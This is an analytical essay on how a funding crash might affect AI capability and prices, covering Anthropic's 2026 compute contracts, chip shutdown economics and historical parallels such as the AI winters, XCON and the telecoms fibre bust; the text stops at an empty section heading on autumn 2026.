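Neoclouds are young companies that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out. Nscale and Lambda are examples, and both have signed contracts with Anthropic.

The further a contract is from the user, the longer it lasts and the harder it is to leave, so labs take most of the risk that demand will fall. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic's customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases. On the same date, according to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic had promised its suppliers at least $265.6 billion, or about $25 for every dollar its customers had promised. Anthropic has been trying to narrow the gap by offering cheaper tokens to businesses that sign multi-year deals they can't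 cancel.

The suppliers depend heavily on two customers. DSHR's Blog's *Portents Of Doom* (2026), a critic's list of warning signs, quotes an estimate that customers had contracted to pay the four biggest cloud platforms $2.1 trillion, about half of it owed by OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft, Google and Amazon could probably survive losing that money, since they have large profitable businesses outside AI. But they don't have much cash to spare. *Investment Ahead of Revenue* (Goswami, 2026) cites a projection that the largest cloud companies' building programmes would use 94% of their operating cash flow after dividends and share buybacks. A neocloud with large debts and only a few tenants would be in trouble much sooner.

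### Suppliers that fund their customers

Some of the money that suppliers invest in AI companies comes back to them as spending on their products. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which agreed to buy millions of Nvidia's chips. According to Goswami, OpenAI's finance chief said that "most of the money will go back to Nvidia". AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million of its shares as part of a chip deal. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported that Amazon would invest $5 billion in Anthropic, with an option for up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic committed more than $100 billion to Amazon over ten years. In November Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft joined a $26 billion private share sale alongside Anthropic's stock market listing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred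 by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

Suppliers in other industries also finance their customers. Boeing, for example, helps airlines pay for its aircraft. If a lab failed, a supplier that had invested in it could lose both sales and the value of its stake. DSHR's Blog points out that Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia reported $69.2 billion of gains outside their operating businesses in the first quarter of 2026, much of it from increases in the estimated value of their investments. If OpenAI sold shares at a lower valuation, its investors would have to report losses, and they might then be less willing to fund anyone else.

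Some of Anthropic's funding would also become more expensive or disappear when the company was weakest. Broadcom may accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, a form of debt that can convert into shares, in place of rent on its chips. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) reports that if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. With annual compounding, $1 billion of notes would grow to $1.54 billion after five years at 9%, or $1.84 billion at 13%. Rijo also reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets.

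According to Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon's loan facility becomes available to Anthropic as Amazon delivers the compute it has promised, so Anthropic's access to the money depends partly on Amazon's progress.

Broadcom has also taken on risk that would otherwise fall on lenders. In a $63 billion deal, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will make up any shortfall between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the debt. For example, if the lenders were still owed $10 billion and the equipment sold for $4 billion, Broadcom would pay $3.25 billion and the lenders would lose $2.75 billion. Broadcom's maximum liability is about $43 billion, roughly what it would owe on $59 billion of debt if the equipment were worthless. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor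 at Columbia, told Fortune that guarantees like this can protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

### Anthropic's take-or-pay contracts

Under a take-or-pay commitment, a customer owes a minimum whether or not it uses what it booked. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) quotes Anthropic's prospectus on its contract with Google: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference". If the minimum for a year were $10 billion and Anthropic used only $6 billion of computing, it would still owe $10 billion.

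The largest contracts Anthropic has described are below. Most of the terms come from Tom's Hardware, and the newer minimum commitments with Google and Microsoft come from TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google*.

| Supplier | Amount | Ends | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (chip leases) | About $161.2 billion | After five years | No, except on default |
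| Google | At least $121.3 billion | 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaks the contract |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion | 2033 | Only after a serious breach, or for undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as late delivery |
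| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | Yes, for $34.9 billion of it |
| AMD | Probably over $20 billion | Not stated | Only if AMD seriously breaks the contract |

These add up to about $666 billion. Anthropic also expects to receive $125 billion to $150 billion of Google-designed chips between 2028 and 2031, which brings the total to roughly $800 billion, the figure widely reported in the press. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns that such tallies mix firm commitments with spending that may never happen. Anthropic's own total on 10 November was $900.9 billion, which excludes the later Google chips and presumably includes deals the company didn't describe individually.

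Anthropic can get out of the SpaceXAI contract and most of the Lambda one, which together make up about 23% of the $666 billion. Lambda failed to secure a building in time, so either side can now cancel $34.9 billion of the Lambda contract, but Anthropic says it doesn't currently intend to. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports company figures showing that $213.8 billion, or 24%, of what was then an $895.4 billion total depended on termination rights or on conditions that Anthropic and its suppliers had yet to meet.

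Anthropic's payments for compute start fairly low and then rise. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 and a total of $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. That leaves $380.9 billion for the 39 months after September 2027, or about $117 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was running at about $68 billion a year. If revenue stayed at that rate, the payments would exceed it by about $49 billion a year, before salaries and other costs.

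Anthropic had about $132 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough to cover that gap for under three years. It raised more in November through a record $81.3 billion listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Leaving SpaceXAI would save about $37 billion a year at the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, but Anthropic would have less computing power to sell. SpaceX can also end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to its prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026), and it needs chips to train its Grok models. Anthropic could therefore lose this capacity even if its own finances were healthy.

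### When an owner switches a chip off

If a lab stopped paying its computing supplier, the supplier would still own the chips and would have to decide whether to keep them running. The purchase price wouldn't affect this decision, because switching the chips off wouldn't recover the money.

Let K be the price of a chip, H the number of hours it will work, c the cost of running it for an hour and p the hourly rent it earns. Then

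- buying a new chip makes sense if p > K/H + c;
- running an existing chip makes sense if p > c.

A chip that costs $40,000 and runs around the clock for five years works for 43,800 hours, so buying it costs about $0.91 an hour. If the chip and its share of the cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, power adds about $0.11 an hour. When hourly rents are below $1.02 and owners expect them to stay there, nobody buys new chips. But existing chips keep running until rents fall below $0.11, a further drop of almost 90%.

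Lower rents would make tokens much cheaper. On the hypothetical eight-chip server in the previous section, a million tokens would cost $1.33 at a rent of $3 per chip, $0.45 at $1.02, and about $0.05 at $0.11. These prices assume that the server is fully busy, which is less likely after a collapse in demand.

Interest on a loan doesn't change the decision to keep a chip running either, since the owner owes it whether the chip is on or off. It does affect the decision to buy. At 9% interest over five years, the purchase costs $1.14 an hour instead of $0.91, which raises the rent needed to justify a new chip to $1.25. Staff, repairs and buildings add to the running cost. If they came to $0.30 an hour, owners would switch chips off when rent fell below $0.41 instead of $0.11.

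A half-built data centre falls between the two cases, because only the money still to be spent affects whether finishing it is worthwhile. If an owner has already spent $20,000 of the $40,000 per chip and can't recover it, finishing construction makes sense at any rent above $0.57. Some construction would therefore continue even after investors regretted starting it.

Take-or-pay contracts give labs a similar reason to keep serving customers. A lab pays for a minimum amount of capacity even if it doesn't use it all, so selling tokens cheaply would be better than leaving that capacity idle.

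### The likely order of cuts

Companies short of money would cut first where they save the most cash and lose the least income. Applied to the whole chain, that suggests the following order:

| Order | What goes | Effect on capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | New data centres | Slower progress later |
| 2 | Large training runs | Best existing capability stops rising or rises more slowly |
| 3 | Free and subsidised products | Volume of use falls |
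| 4 | Small application companies | Volume of use falls |
| 5 | Paid serving | Best available capability could fall |

If funding fell, companies would cut spending on new data centres first, because these cost the most and bring in no revenue until they open. DSHR's Blog cites a warning from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, that disappointing returns could cause a sudden withdrawal of finance and a long slump in investment. But signed contracts and half-finished buildings would delay the effect, so computing capacity might keep growing for a year or two after new orders stopped.

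Training is tempting to cut because, together with research and internal use, it took at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic had moved half of that to paying customers, it could have more than doubled the compute it used to serve them. In a compute shortage, that would quickly bring in a lot of money. But if customers had left, Anthropic would have no use for the freed chips, and cutting training would save cash only where it could cancel the contract or rent the chips to someone else.

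Labs would also be afraid to be the first to cut spending. Goswami compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company spends heavily because overspending costs it money while falling behind could destroy it. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from recent models, so a lab that stopped releasing new ones could lose its customers within a year. Labs would probably keep funding the cheaper work that improves existing models and drop the largest training runs and the most speculative research.

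A company that loses funding might cut free products before it cuts training. OpenAI closed Sora in March 2026 while continuing to train new models. Ending free access would save Anthropic little, because it used at most 7% of the company's compute in the first half of the year. OpenAI would save much more by restricting free ChatGPT, but it would lose people who might later subscribe.

Small application companies come fourth when ranked by cost, but some would probably fail first. A start-up that charges each customer $20 a month and spends $30 on their tokens relies on investors to cover the loss, and it may have only a year of cash. AI companies received 87% of venture capital funding, according to an economist quoted in DSHR's Blog, so a loss of confidence in AI would leave many start-ups unable to raise more money. Their customers would lose the product but could often get the same model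 from the lab that made it.

Paid access to models should last longest, because switching off a paid model would lose a company like Anthropic far more money than it saved. A lab under pressure could still withdraw a model if another earned more on the same chips. Suppose a frontier model earns $0.50 per chip-hour after its customers cut back, and a smaller model earns $0.80. The lab would keep the chips running but make more money by giving them to the smaller model, so users could lose the best model even if the supply of computing didn't shrink.

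### What could break the rule

The rule holds only if somebody can keep the chips running, which isn't always the case in bankruptcy. US law allows a bankrupt company to keep operating while it reorganises its debts, and a buyer who gets the equipment cheaply has good reason to use it. But lenders may fight over who owns the chips, suppliers may demand cash in advance, and customers may leave because they no longer trust the service. An interruption of a few weeks would matter a lot to a hospital or a bank.

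Andrew Giudici of the credit rating agency KBRA told Fortune that Google's chips are riskier to lease to a new tenant than Nvidia's, because fewer customers can use them. If Anthropic failed, Google might be the main bidder for much of Anthropic's Broadcom equipment. Google would probably still run the chips, but at a rent favorable to itself.

Losing staff could do more harm than a change of owner. Serving a model takes engineers who understand the software, as Anthropic's hard-to-trace faults in 2025 showed. Many AI employees receive part of their pay in shares, so a crash in share prices would cut their pay and give the best of them a reason to leave. A new owner might then have the weights and the chips but struggle to fix faults or keep the servers fully used, and users would get worse output from the same weights.

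An owner with a take-or-pay power contract must pay for the electricity whether or not it uses it, so its running cost is below $0.11 an hour and it will keep its chips on for longer. But if it can sell the electricity to others, it has to count the income it gives up as a running cost. If the price of power tripled, the chip in the example would have to earn $0.34 an hour to justify staying on. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic has promised to reduce its power use at times of peak demand, so some of its capacity may go off for hours at a time in any case.

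Finally, the chips may go to other work. Capelouto (2026) reports in *Google and Microsoft were in talks for Nscale compute deal* that both companies had wanted capacity in West Virginia that Anthropic ended up renting for $45 billion. If Anthropic alone lost its funding, rivals would probably take over much of its computing capacity. Its users would lose Claude but could switch to a competing model running on some of the same chips. Owners could also use the chips for advertising systems, scientific simulation or their own research, leaving less capacity for chatbots even with every chip in use.

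### Whether a crash would make AI cheaper or dearer

Goswami thinks AI is a "productive bubble" whose infrastructure will probably outlast the companies that paid for it. Investors who paid for fibre-optic cable in the 1990s mostly lost their money, he says, but later businesses used the cable cheaply. The shutdown rule supports this argument, because owners with idle chips will accept any rent above the running cost. Labs will pass some of the saving on to win customers, so more people could afford AI than before the crash.

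DSHR's Blog disagrees and, like the critics, holds that investors subsidise today's prices. It adds that business customers began to reconsider as soon as the subsidies shrank. If so, a crash would end the low prices and leave only the customers who could pay the full cost.

The main disagreement is about whether current prices cover costs. Anthropic's prices cover the cost of serving its models, so the company wouldn't have to raise them just because investors left. OpenAI's published figures don't show whether its prices do, so investors may have been paying for some of its serving as well as its research. Prices are most likely to rise on free products and flat-rate plans for heavy users.

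Competition also limits price increases. According to DSHR's Blog, a million input tokens and a million output tokens together cost $5.22 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and $35 for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek may be subsidising its price too, as the blog notes, but any company with chips can serve an open-weight model. A lab that raised its prices sharply would lose customers who were content with slightly weaker answers.

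The two sides also tend to imagine different crashes. If customers stop buying, chips stand idle and rents fall towards the running cost. But investors could withdraw while customers were still queuing, perhaps because interest rates rose or another part of the financial system failed. Nobody would then build new capacity, existing servers would stay full, and prices would rise. Lenders can cause this by demanding faster repayment. If a lender wants its money back in two years instead of five, the $40,000 chip costs $2.28 an hour to pay off, and the rent needed to justify buying one rises from $1.02 to $2.39 an hour.

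Anthropic was still short of compute in autumn 2026, so a loss of funding alone would probably have raised prices at first. A glut of compute would have required demand to fall, or new data centres to open faster than customers arrived.

Even a glut wouldn't last forever, because chips fail and wear out. Owners would not replace them while rents stayed below $1.02, so capacity would shrink until rents rose enough to make buying worthwhile again. This could take several years. Global spending on AI infrastructure more than doubled in 2025, to $318 billion, according to figures that Goswami cites, so a large share of the chips in use are still new. AI could therefore be cheap for the first few years after a crash, then become scarce if investors stayed away.

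## Earlier collapses in AI funding and in telecoms

Funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again from about 1987, in periods known as AI winters. The telecoms industry had a comparable crash in 2001 and 2002, after companies had buried far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed. The AI winters cut funding but left ability mostly intact, because researchers kept what they had learned. However, few people depended on the AI systems of those years, so there was little ability in use to lose.

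### The Lighthill report

In 1972 the Science Research Council, which funded much of Britain's university research, asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outsider's view of AI. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and the council published his survey in the *Lighthill Report* (1973).

Lighthill sorted AI research into three groups. One aimed to automate particular jobs, such as reading printed text. Another used computers to model the brain. The third, which he called building robots, copied human skills such as seeing, talking or common-sense reasoning inside a small artificial world, often a table-top with coloured blocks. He found respectable progress in the first two groups but very little in the third, which was all that linked the other two as a single field.

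Researchers had invited this kind of judgement by predicting rapid progress. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, declared in 1960 that machines would be able to do any job in an organisation in "much less than 25 years", as quoted by the historian Thomas Haigh in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM). In 1972, scientists were still writing to Lighthill that a machine might have all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and surpass people by 2000.

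Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has to choose among 10 options at each step of a plan, a 10-step plan has 10¹⁰ possible versions and a 13-step plan has 10¹³. A computer 1,000 times faster could therefore search plans only three steps longer. The programs that avoided this problem stored a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow subject. His best example was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. Ten years later, companies raised a lot of money on the same idea.

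According to the report's online archive, the council commissioned an unbiased view, but Haigh writes that the council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in Britain. The council invited replies to the report. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), Michie defended his laboratory's work and argued for more funding.

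An archive account describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders after the 1973 Lighthill report, which lasted almost a decade. The next large effort began with a meeting in September 1982 and became part of the Alvey programme, a £350 million government scheme for computing research. AI was only one part of that scheme, so the £350 million overstates the recovery in AI funding. Accounts of the Lighthill report rarely say how much money the Science Research Council withdrew. Some claim that the report completely dismantled British AI research, but groups at Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex carried on.

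### The American cuts of the 1970s

ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined. Most of the money went to MIT and Stanford, which did not have to compete formally for it or commit to specific results. Congress then barred the agency from funding work that had no direct military use, and ARPA became DARPA. Most accounts call this law the Mansfield amendment and date it to 1969, but Haigh dates the restriction to 1973. Both dates could be right if Congress first restricted military research in general and later tightened the rule for ARPA.

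The roboticist Hans Moravec later recalled talk at DARPA of teaching researchers a lesson by cutting contracts of $2 million a year "to almost nothing". One well-known case is speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon University, where DARPA wanted a system that would obey a pilot's spoken commands. But the system Carnegie Mellon built understood English only when the words came in an expected order. The university's best system, HARPY, did well largely because its designers had built the possible sentences into it.

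Histories of AI often say that DARPA cancelled a $3 million-a-year contract for speech-understanding research in 1974. That date is hard to reconcile with the programme's timetable, since it ran for five years from 1971 and Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two systems when it ended in 1976. DARPA may have refused to pay for a follow-up programme, or cut a different contract.

The cuts fell on a few famous laboratories, and Haigh argues that the field as a whole had no winter in the 1970s. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, or about 23% a year, during the supposed worst of the winter. Membership is cheap and reflects interest rather than funding, so the figures don't prove that the big laboratories were well funded, but they do show that AI research was spreading while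 its largest American sponsor was becoming stricter.

Some of the ability that seemed to disappear had never existed. The most admired program of the time was SHRDLU, written by Terry Winograd at MIT, which answered typed questions about a simulated table of blocks. Opinion of SHRDLU fell after 1973, although the program hadn't changed. Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the famous demonstration and that the program was unreliable even in its tiny simulated world.

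### Expert systems

The second boom was built on expert systems. To make one, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist and turned the specialist's judgement into "if this, then that" rules for a program to apply. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the leading promoter, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's decisions.

Haigh's *Communications of the ACM* column *How the AI Boom Went Bust* recounts how politicians were persuaded that Japan's Fifth Generation project, a state-backed plan for intelligent computers, threatened American industry. Public funding followed in the US, Britain and Europe. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts private investment at about $1 billion in 1985. Other histories give the same figure for companies' spending on AI, mostly on their own departments, so it is better treated as a rough estimate.

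### XCON and the cost of upkeep

The showpiece expert system was XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) began using in 1980. DEC sold its computers in parts, and a customer's order might leave out a cable or include a part that didn't fit. XCON checked each order and worked out a complete configuration. By 1986 it had handled about 80,000 orders, with a reported accuracy of 95% to 98%.

XCON began with 480 rules. By 1987 it had 6,200, and about half of them changed every year, or about 60 a week, according to Soloway et al. (1987), *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*. Each change could disrupt rules that the engineers hadn't touched. A system with n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might interfere with each other. XCON had about 115,000 such pairs at the start and 19 million in 1987. Most pairs never interacted in practice, but somebody had to know which ones did. XCON's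 performance was still satisfactory, as Soloway et al. reported, but changing it was getting harder, so DEC was rewriting it in a new language designed for easier maintenance.

By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its internal expert systems. Whether they were worth the money depends on how much the systems saved, and accounts differ. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Another account gives $25 million a year for XCON, and a third gives $40 million over six years, which is less than $7 million a year. If each member of staff cost $100,000 a year (an assumed figure), upkeep came to $5.9 million a year, about 15% of the savings in the first account and nearly 90% in the third. The third figure looks like a garbled copy of the first, but all three seem to come from DEC's own estimates.

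Historians agree that XCON had become too expensive to maintain by the early 1990s, though they seldom say when DEC stopped using it. Faults degraded Claude in 2025, but XCON's answers could get worse even if nothing in it broke, because DEC's products kept changing. A rule base left unchanged for a year would have fallen well behind them. The knowledge in the rules was also of little use to anyone but DEC.

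Few other companies could afford DEC's level of upkeep. Haigh thinks the market collapsed because businesses that bought software to replace experts had to hire new experts to maintain it, at a time when AI specialists were scarce and expensive. Senator adds that the systems often automated only a small part of a job. A program that diagnosed illness, for example, didn't save doctors much time, because diagnosis takes up little of their day.

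### The Lisp machines

Most AI researchers wrote their programs in the language Lisp, and two MIT spinoffs, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run it. The market for these machines began to decline in 1987, but the companies took until the early 1990s to fail. Histories often say instead that an industry worth half a billion dollars disappeared in 1987 alone.

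Better general-purpose hardware beat the specialised Lisp machines. The Lisp blog lemonodor (2007) quotes the investor and programmer Paul Graham recalling that Lisp software ran as fast on ordinary Sun workstations as on a Symbolics machine. He also found the specialised machines needlessly complicated, so he switched. A former Symbolics employee quoted there admitted that the company had been slow to see this because its staff believed their own "dogma".

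This part of the collapse raised AI capability per dollar, even though the companies that had sold that capability went under. Customers could run much the same Lisp programs on cheaper machines. The elaborate programming tools that came with the Lisp machines did largely fall out of use along with the hardware. The cheaper computers also helped researchers working on neural networks, a rival approach. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* credits these computers with providing enough computing power to run networks with many layers.

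### Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation

DARPA responded to Japan with the Strategic Computing Initiative. Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), the standard history, puts its cost at an extra $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. That money also paid for chip manufacturing and computer design, so the total is a poor measure of how much funding AI gained in the boom or lost afterwards.

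DARPA had sold the programme by promising specific machines. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* lists them as an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, battle management software for the Navy and robotic vehicles for the Army. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes a disagreement within the agency about making such promises. Robert Kahn, who had conceived much of the programme, thought it foolish to promise applications of uncertain research. The agency's director, Robert Cooper, was willing to promise them, and he got the funding.

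DARPA gave up its robotic vehicle project at the end of 1987 and cancelled new spending on AI the following year. Its leaders shifted the programme's remaining work to fast numerical computing. Disappointment was one cause, and the Reagan administration's budget cuts were another. The programme's speech recognition work had gone well, and its vehicle work at Carnegie Mellon became a foundation for later self-driving research.

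Japan's Fifth Generation project ran for about the ten years its planners had intended and closed in the early 1990s without reaching its original goals. Its research institute then gave its software away, but much of it was written for the project's own unusual computers, and few people used it. Publishing a system keeps it from being lost, but people may still stop using it.

Drew McDermott of Yale had described the collapse in advance at a 1984 conference panel on "The Dark Ages of AI". He imagined that Strategic Computing would fail because its vehicles wouldn't drive, that the Japanese project would go nowhere, that every start-up would close and that researchers would rename their projects to avoid the word AI. Not every start-up closed. The best-known expert system companies shrank, but Carnegie Group and Inference lasted until they were bought in 1998 and 1999, and Intellicorp lasted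 until 2019. He was right about the renaming, as companies that had called their rule-based programs expert systems began to call them "business logic".

### How long recovery took

The second winter lasted between one and two and a half decades, depending on what one counts. Haigh gives three measures across two columns, *How the AI Boom Went Bust* and Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*:

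| Measure | High point | Low point | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance at AI conferences | 1986 | About 1999 | Early 2010s |
| Mentions of AI in English-language books | 1980s | Under a third of the peak in 2010, still falling | 2010s |
| Turing Awards, computing's highest prize, for AI | 1994 | None from 1995 to 2010 | 2011 |

These measures follow fashion and prestige more closely than money. They are also mainly American and British. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

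### Whether the winters cut only funding

The best AI programs kept improving through the second winter. Lighthill had written that the recognition of handwriting "appears completely out of reach", but Bell Labs built neural networks that read handwritten digits, and in 1996 NCR put them into machines that processed bank cheques. IBM had been working on speech recognition since the 1970s, using statistics from a large body of text to guess each word from the words before it. In 1984 its system had a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe needed all night to transcribe a sentence. By the end of the 1990s ordinary home computers could transcribe continuous speech. IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, beat the world champion in 1997.

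Most of this work came from people the cuts hardly affected. IBM and Bell Labs paid for their own research, and IBM didn't classify its speech work as AI. Universities kept their AI courses, and Haigh has found no sign that established professors left the field in large numbers. But grants became scarcer, and there were fewer places for students and junior researchers.

Expert systems also stayed in use, on a smaller scale. From 1989 the main American AI association ran a conference that accepted only papers about systems already in use. By Senator's count, the number of papers fell from 30 in the first year to 18 in 1996. Of the 159 papers in those eight years, 37 had "expert" in their titles. Rule-based programs also became part of databases and network security software. Cyc, a collection of hand-written common-sense knowledge begun in the 1980s, moved to a private company in 1994 and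 grew to 30 million rules.

The clearest loss of knowledge happened inside the field, and funding was only part of the reason. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that the simplest neural networks could recognise only a limited range of patterns. Networks with more layers didn't have this weakness, but nobody had a good way to train them. By the 1980s the leading AI textbooks had dropped the subject, with one dismissing it in two sentences. In 1994 the head of an AI group at Manchester listed neural networks as the most recent of the field's successes, although the first ones dated from the 1950s. Psychologists, physicists and electrical engineers had kept the idea alive, partly under the name of pattern recognition. A method that made deeper networks trainable was published in 1986, shortly before the boom in expert systems ended.

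The usual lesson, that funding cuts don't reduce AI capability, is right about the best existing capability, which, as far as anyone can tell, never fell. It is less reliable for deployed systems. Companies abandoned many expert systems in the 1990s, and a firm that dismissed the people who understood its system's rules lost an ability it had been using. The lesson also doesn't account for progress that might have happened without the cuts. Neural networks needed computing power and data that didn't exist in 1975, so more money might have made little difference, but nobody can rule out that the winters delayed them by years.

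### The telecoms crash

The telecoms boom rested on a statistic in an April 1998 US Commerce Department report, which stated that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. At that rate, traffic would grow about 12.5-fold each year and about 25,000-fold over four years.

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T, collected measurements and found that internet traffic was only about doubling each year, or growing about 16-fold in four years. His slides, *Internet growth myths*, show that the claim of faster growth still appeared, without hard data, in Business Week in October 2000 and in a book by a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission.

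The claim's origins are unclear. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003), a post on a security blog, found that the Commerce report cited a telephone interview with someone at the market research firm JD Power. In *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) noted that the report also cited a company's white paper, which attributed the claim to Mike O'Dell of UUNet. UUNet was one of the largest internet carriers and belonged to the telecoms company WorldCom. In a follow-up message (2010), Odlyzko explained that O'Dell and his colleague John Sidgmore had mostly been talking about the capacity of UUNet's own network. Their statements about its growth were later repeated as a claim about traffic on the whole internet.

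Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables, didn't believe the myth of faster traffic growth. It correctly planned on traffic doubling each year, yet still went bankrupt. It had assumed that rivals would struggle to get the special cable, ships and permits, but many of them believed the myth and entered the market.

Estimates of the money spent vary widely, because some count only the cables and others count all telecoms equipment or the fall in share prices. The title of TaoSecurity's post puts the cost of the error at $200 billion. Another popular figure is that less than 5% of the fibre was in use after the crash, and writers usually repeat it without a source. It can mean that 95% of strands had no equipment attached or that connected strands carried little traffic, and those are different problems. Still, nobody disputes that the surplus was very large, and a simple formula shows why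 it mattered so much who was right about growth. If capacity is S times the traffic, and traffic multiplies by g each year, the surplus lasts

T = log S / log g years.

With 5% of the fiber in use, capacity was 20 times traffic. At the mythical growth rate, traffic would have used up the surplus in about 14 months. At the real rate, that would have taken more than four years, even if nobody built anything else. In practice the surplus could last longer, because engineers can replace the equipment at the ends of a cable to send more data through the same fiber.

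WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in July 2002, after admitting that it had hidden billions of dollars of costs. The company had more than $100 billion of assets, which made its bankruptcy the largest in US history at the time. Its network kept running during the bankruptcy, and the company emerged in 2004 under the name MCI and was later bought by Verizon. Owners competed to fill their cables, as the shutdown rule predicts, and bandwidth prices fell steeply. The surplus capacity later helped carry online video and cloud computing.

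Internet traffic kept growing every year through the telecoms crash, even though investors had lost faith in the companies. Expert systems lost their investors and their users at about the same time, and took much longer to come back.

### How the AI industry of 2026 differs

The first difference is revenue. In the 1970s, a few officials could seriously damage AI by changing their minds. Haigh writes that the field was vulnerable because its work was concentrated in a handful of laboratories, only a government could afford the computers, and it had nothing to sell. The 1980s boom had paying customers, but its revenue of $1 billion a year would be roughly $3 billion in 2026 money. Anthropic alone took in more than five times that in the third quarter of 2026.

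Revenue doesn't fully protect AI from a collapse, because expert systems also had paying customers until those customers decided that the systems cost too much to run. DEC's customers didn't pay for XCON directly, so its future depended on DEC's view of its value. Many businesses now use AI in the same way, as a tool whose benefit they have to estimate. But a business can cancel a language model contract without dismissing a team of 59, and can resume it as easily, so the use of AI can probably fall and recover faster than it could in 1989.

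The second difference is that some developers publish their weights. DEC's rules stayed inside DEC, and the Lisp machines' software depended on hardware that companies had stopped making. Copies of an open-weight model sit on thousands of computers around the world, so a company's bankruptcy can't remove it. The model also needs less maintenance than XCON did, because it has no rule for each of DEC's cables and a change in the catalogue wouldn't break it. A user could paste the new catalogue into the request, though the model's knowledge of the wider world would slowly go out of date. The drawback, as Senator notes, is that people can barely inspect the knowledge in the weights, whereas an engineer could read XCON's rules one by one.

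The hardware is in a different position too. Small companies made the Lisp machines, mostly for research laboratories, and general workstations, which had a much larger market, overtook them. AI chips are now the mass-market product, and some of the world's richest companies make them. A cheaper rival could still overtake them, which would hurt Nvidia's investors, but users would gain, as they did in 1987.

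The comparison with fibre is less comforting. Glass in the ground lasts for decades, while the illustrative chip in the previous section works for five years. Suppose that owners stop buying, that the equipment is evenly spread in age, and that it lasts L years. A fraction t/L of it has then gone after t years, and the surplus ends when

S(1 − t/L) = gᵗ.

With S = 20 and demand doubling each year, as in telecoms, the two cases come out like this:

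| | Fibre, 25-year life | Chips, 5-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus ends after | About 4 years | 3 years |
| Share of equipment still working then | About 84% | 40% |
| Last of the old equipment stops working | About 21 years later | 2 years later |

The two surpluses are similar in length, but the owners of fibre then had two more decades of use from cable that others had paid for, while the owners of chips would have to start buying again almost at once. The chips of 2026 are younger than the formula assumes, which would delay the worst of it by a year or two. Data centre buildings and power connections last much longer than the chips, so they are AI's closest equivalent to buried cable.

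When telecoms companies went bankrupt, most of their cable was idle, so a cut in new construction made no difference to users for years. Anthropic was still short of compute in autumn 2026, so it had no spare capacity to make up for a similar cut.

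## The tightening of AI finance in autumn 2026

In October and November 2026, technology shares fell sharply, and some AI companies struggled to raise money. This partly tests the earlier prediction that companies would cut new data centres first and paid serving last.

### The fall in technology shares

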